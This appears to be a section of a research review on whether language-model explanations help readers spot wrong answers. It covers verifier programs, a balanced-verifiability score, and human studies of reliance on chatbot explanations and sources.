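Expert verdicts can also help build better automated checks. In *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), a language model writes short Python programs that predict whether an answer is right. The model starts from labelled answers and drafts several groups of these programs. It then reviews examples that a group wrongly accepted or rejected, suggests what is missing or too strict, and writes up to three revised groups. After 20 rounds of revision, the system keeps the group that best matches the labels. In the paper's tests, that group contained between one and six programs.

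On a test of complicated function calls, the F1 score for checks by GPT-5.4 improved from 30.1 to 85.1, and the score for those by Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 55.6 to 96.4. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. These figures are probably too high, because the system chose the checks using the same labelled answers that it was scored on.

A better test applied the finished checks to another model's answers to the same questions. Gemini's checks still did well, scoring 74.3 compared with 23.7 for its first draft. GPT-5.4's checks scored 49.7, the same as its first draft, so its revisions had apparently fitted patterns particular to the model that wrote the original answers.

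Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested mathematics, code, function calls and instruction following, where a program can often determine whether an answer is right. Explanations would be a harder test, but some of their errors suit this approach. If reviewers marked a few heartbeat explanations as wrong because of a misranked peak, a model could write the missing rule, and the program could apply it to every explanation with almost no extra work. The developer would need to keep some expert labels out of the search to measure how well the new rule works and check whether it rejects correct explanations.

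## Whether an explanation helps its reader spot a wrong answer

Most explanations never reach an expert, so the reader is usually the last person who can catch a mistake. An explanation might help by exposing a faulty step, or it might make a wrong answer more convincing. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposed a score that shows which of these happens. The score doesn't depend on whether the explanation is faithful to the model's own reasoning.

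### Balanced verifiability

A rater, who can be a person or a language model, judges whether an answer is right without seeing the explanation. The rater's verdict and the true answer together sort the answers into four groups. A rater then judges the answers with their explanations, and *balanced verifiability* is the average accuracy across the groups:

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}(v_1 + v_2 + v_3 + v_4)$$

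where each $v$ is the share of one group that the rater judges correctly with the explanation. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and two raters read the explanations. One is careful and the other accepts everything. For simplicity, both start from the same unaided verdicts:

| Group | Answers | Careful rater judges correctly | Rater who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
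| Right answer, accepted unaided | 80 | 76 (95%) | 80 (100%) |
| Right answer, rejected unaided | 10 | 7 (70%) | 10 (100%) |
| Wrong answer, rejected unaided | 6 | 5 (83%) | 0 |
| Wrong answer, accepted unaided | 4 | 1 (25%) | 0 |
| Plain accuracy | 100 | 89% | 90% |
| Balanced verifiability | | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The second rater has higher plain accuracy despite catching no errors. The balanced score weights wrong and right answers equally. A rater who rejects every answer also scores 0.50, as does one who ignores the explanation and repeats the unaided verdict.

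The disadvantage is that a few answers can move the score a lot. If the careful rater caught one more of the four wrong answers in the last group, the score would rise from 0.68 to 0.75.

### Nineteen students and forty answers

Zhu and colleagues tested people on 40 answers to competition-level maths problems, half of them wrong. Each of 19 students judged eight answers with explanations and eight others without. Their accuracy was 83.6% without explanations and 80.9% with them.

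This doesn't show that explanations do harm. Each condition had only about 150 judgments, so the difference is about four verdicts and could easily be chance. The students had also passed a maths test to take part, earned more if they judged accurately, and could not use paper or a calculator. They could evidently work out most of the answers themselves, which left little for an explanation to add. The result may not apply to readers who probably can't do that, such as a patient reading about a drug interaction.

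Language models that gave an immediate verdict benefited much more from explanations, with accuracy rising from 55.0% to 84.8%. But when they could reason briefly first, they reached 85.0% without an explanation. With that reasoning step, the three models agreed moderately well with the students, so the team used them as raters in its main tests.

### More accurate models often scored lower

Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower balanced verifiability. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B answered 78% correctly and scored 0.80, while DeepSeek-V3 answered 96% correctly and scored 0.57. The whole gap in verifiability came from wrong answers. When raters had rejected a wrong answer without an explanation, they still rejected it after reading the explanation 76% of the time for Llama and 26% of the time for DeepSeek.

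One exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which had the highest score on the harder maths problems (0.83) although it answered 90% of them correctly.

The scores of very accurate models are also unreliable because they depend on few errors. Qwen3 was right 98% of the time on the harder problems, so half of its score would depend on only about four wrong answers out of 200. A strong model's remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, however it explains them. The raters could reason before judging the bare answers but not before judging the explanations, which may have made the raters easier to persuade when they read explanations.

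Zhu and colleagues also conclude that *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, does not consistently improve verifiability. But in their detailed figures for two small models on four sets of questions, the score was higher after post-training in all eight comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.13. Almost all of the gain came from raters accepting right answers more often, and on average they were no better at catching wrong ones.

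### Restyling an explanation and adding information

The team then rewrote the explanations of three small models without changing the answers. Three of the methods changed only the style. The other two added information:

| Method | Change in score, maths | Change in score, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, precise wording | −0.040 to +0.028 | −0.011 to +0.029 |
| Numbered steps | −0.047 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.037 |
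| Shorter, simpler text | −0.080 to +0.020 | −0.011 to +0.043 |
| Comparison with alternative answers | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
| Marking of doubtful claims | not tested | +0.026 to +0.086 |

On the school maths problems, all three changes of style lowered the score for every model. This included numbered steps, even though a reader can check them one at a time.

Wording that expresses doubt didn't reliably help either. Zhu and colleagues ranked the answers by the model's confidence, measured in three ways, and reworded the explanations for the least confident ones to sound unsure. In most settings, rewording every explanation worked at least as well, and the gain was usually below 0.02. The models' confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong.

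Comparing alternative answers helped raters catch wrong answers in mathematics. Suppose a model gives £36 as the price of a £60 coat after two successive 20% discounts. A second prompt contains this answer and several others to the same question, most of which are £38.40. The model identifies where they differ and rewrites the explanation to warn that the second discount may apply to the reduced price. The final answer stays at £36, but the reader now knows which step to check. For one model on the school problems, raters given the rewritten explanations caught 61% of the wrong answers they had accepted unaided, compared with 42% with the original explanations.

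The method didn't carry over to factual questions. A disagreement about a date doesn't show which date is right, whereas one about a calculation can reveal the faulty step.

For factual questions, the team split each explanation into claims and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label each claim as correct, incorrect or not verifiable. They then added a visible note after every doubtful claim. An explanation of aspirin might read, "It suits children who have flu (NOTE: aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome in children with viral infections)."

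This raised the score for all three models on both sets of factual questions. But the raters were language models, so whether the notes help people is untested. The models that wrote the notes had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a developer with access to Claude could have it answer the question instead. For the strongest models there may be no stronger checker, in which case the labels would have to come from documents or databases.

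Marking a claim has an advantage over rewriting it automatically, as the cardiology system does, because a mistaken note leaves a correct claim on the page, while a mistaken rewrite can replace it with a false one. But fewer than half of that system's flags were real hallucinations, and readers who see many false alarms may start to ignore the notes. They may also assume that a claim without a note is correct.

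### What people do with explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment with people and registered the design and analysis plan in advance. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some responses had an explanation, some had three links to sources, and some had both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta:

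| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with its right answers and reduced agreement with its wrong ones.

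Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer. Without sources, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. An explanation reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 65% to 28% when Theta was wrong.

Sources alone gave the best protection against wrong answers. But by the figures in the table, participants would get more questions right with sources and an explanation together if the chatbot were right more than about 57% of the time, because the extra right answers they accepted due to the explanation would outnumber the extra wrong ones. This assumes that people would treat a more accurate chatbot the same way, which they might not.

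Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the answer as yes, then listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put about half the continent's people in Brazil. Participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. Even then, about 70% agreed with Theta. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, though, and those questions may have been easier for other reasons.

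Sources help most when people open them, but 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Opening the links may not explain the whole difference, because people who click may be more careful anyway. The researchers also found that the sources were real and relevant. In the HalluHard tests, by contrast, models often cited real papers that did not support the claim, and a link like that could reassure a reader who never opens it.

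Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, similarly found that some users always checked a chatbot's answers and others never did, even with fact-checking tools available. A "verify" button will therefore do little for readers who never check, though they need it most.

### Fluency, warmth and warnings

Readers can judge how well a text is written more easily than whether its facts are right. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarises a study in which people rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

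Yazan and colleagues found that a warm tone also made people agree more with incorrect answers. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". The researchers suggest that options to verify the information may restore some scepticism.

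A warning can help people judge a text. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), a warning about hallucinations lowered how accurate people thought fabricated texts were, but didn't affect their ratings of genuine ones. *Judging interactions of a Chatbot* (Kellij and Kerstholt, 2025) found no significant change in trust when a chatbot displayed its reliability as a number or a colour. The results don't necessarily conflict, because judging a particular text is different from trusting a chatbot in general.

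### Experts and lay readers

People who know the subject should be harder to mislead. Feustel, Rach and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, tested this with explanations of a program's decisions about loans and diabetes risk. Nine AI experts and eleven lay readers compared responses that an OpenAI model had written with responses from fixed templates. They rated factual correctness from 1 to 5:

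| Explanations | Experts: template | Experts: model | Lay readers: template | Lay readers: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| SHAP scores only | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

The experts considered the model's explanations clearly less accurate than the templates. Lay readers rated the model's explanations slightly higher for accuracy, but that difference was not significant. Both groups found the model's explanations more coherent, plausible and useful.

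The two groups gave the model almost the same overall rating but disagreed about the templates. Feustel and colleagues suggest that lay readers mistake fluency for accuracy, but lay readers may instead have marked the templates down because the wording was stiff and technical.

The experts' advantage was clearest with the SHAP scores. The researchers had reversed the scale so that positive values pointed towards a favourable decision. The prompt explained this, but the model sometimes reverted to the usual meaning and got the direction wrong. Lay readers partly noticed the problem and also gave lower ratings, but they still preferred the model's responses overall.

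These ratings are impressions rather than error counts, and the raters barely agreed about factual correctness. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, experts scored 0.02 and lay readers 0.04, even though the calculation used only the three most consistent people in each group. A single expert's impression of an explanation's accuracy is therefore weak evidence unless the expert checks each claim against the reference.

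### Readers as the final check

A reader who accepts or rejects answers acts as a verifier, so the same measures apply. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and its readers behave like the participants who saw Theta's explanations. They would accept 78.2% of the right answers and 82.8% of the wrong ones. Of the answers they accepted, 10.5% would be wrong, compared with 10% if they accepted every answer. If they saw sources instead of explanations, 9.4% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

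This is close to a worst case, because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. The maths students would do much better. If they judged right and wrong answers equally well, with 80.9% accuracy on each, only about 2.6% of the answers they accepted would be wrong. So readers are a useful final check when they can work out the answer themselves, but people mostly consult a chatbot about questions they can't answer.

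A developer who expects readers to catch errors should test this by showing people like the intended users a known mix of right and wrong answers and counting how many wrong ones they reject. Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute, since participants rated Theta's right and wrong explanations equally. Automatically optimising prompts for these ratings is also risky, because it could select a prompt that makes errors more persuasive.

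When readers lack the knowledge to judge an answer, it has to be checked before they see it. If a claim is still in doubt, showing a note and a quotation of the relevant passage beside it would at least mean readers don't have to open a link. None of these studies tested that combination on patients or loan applicants.
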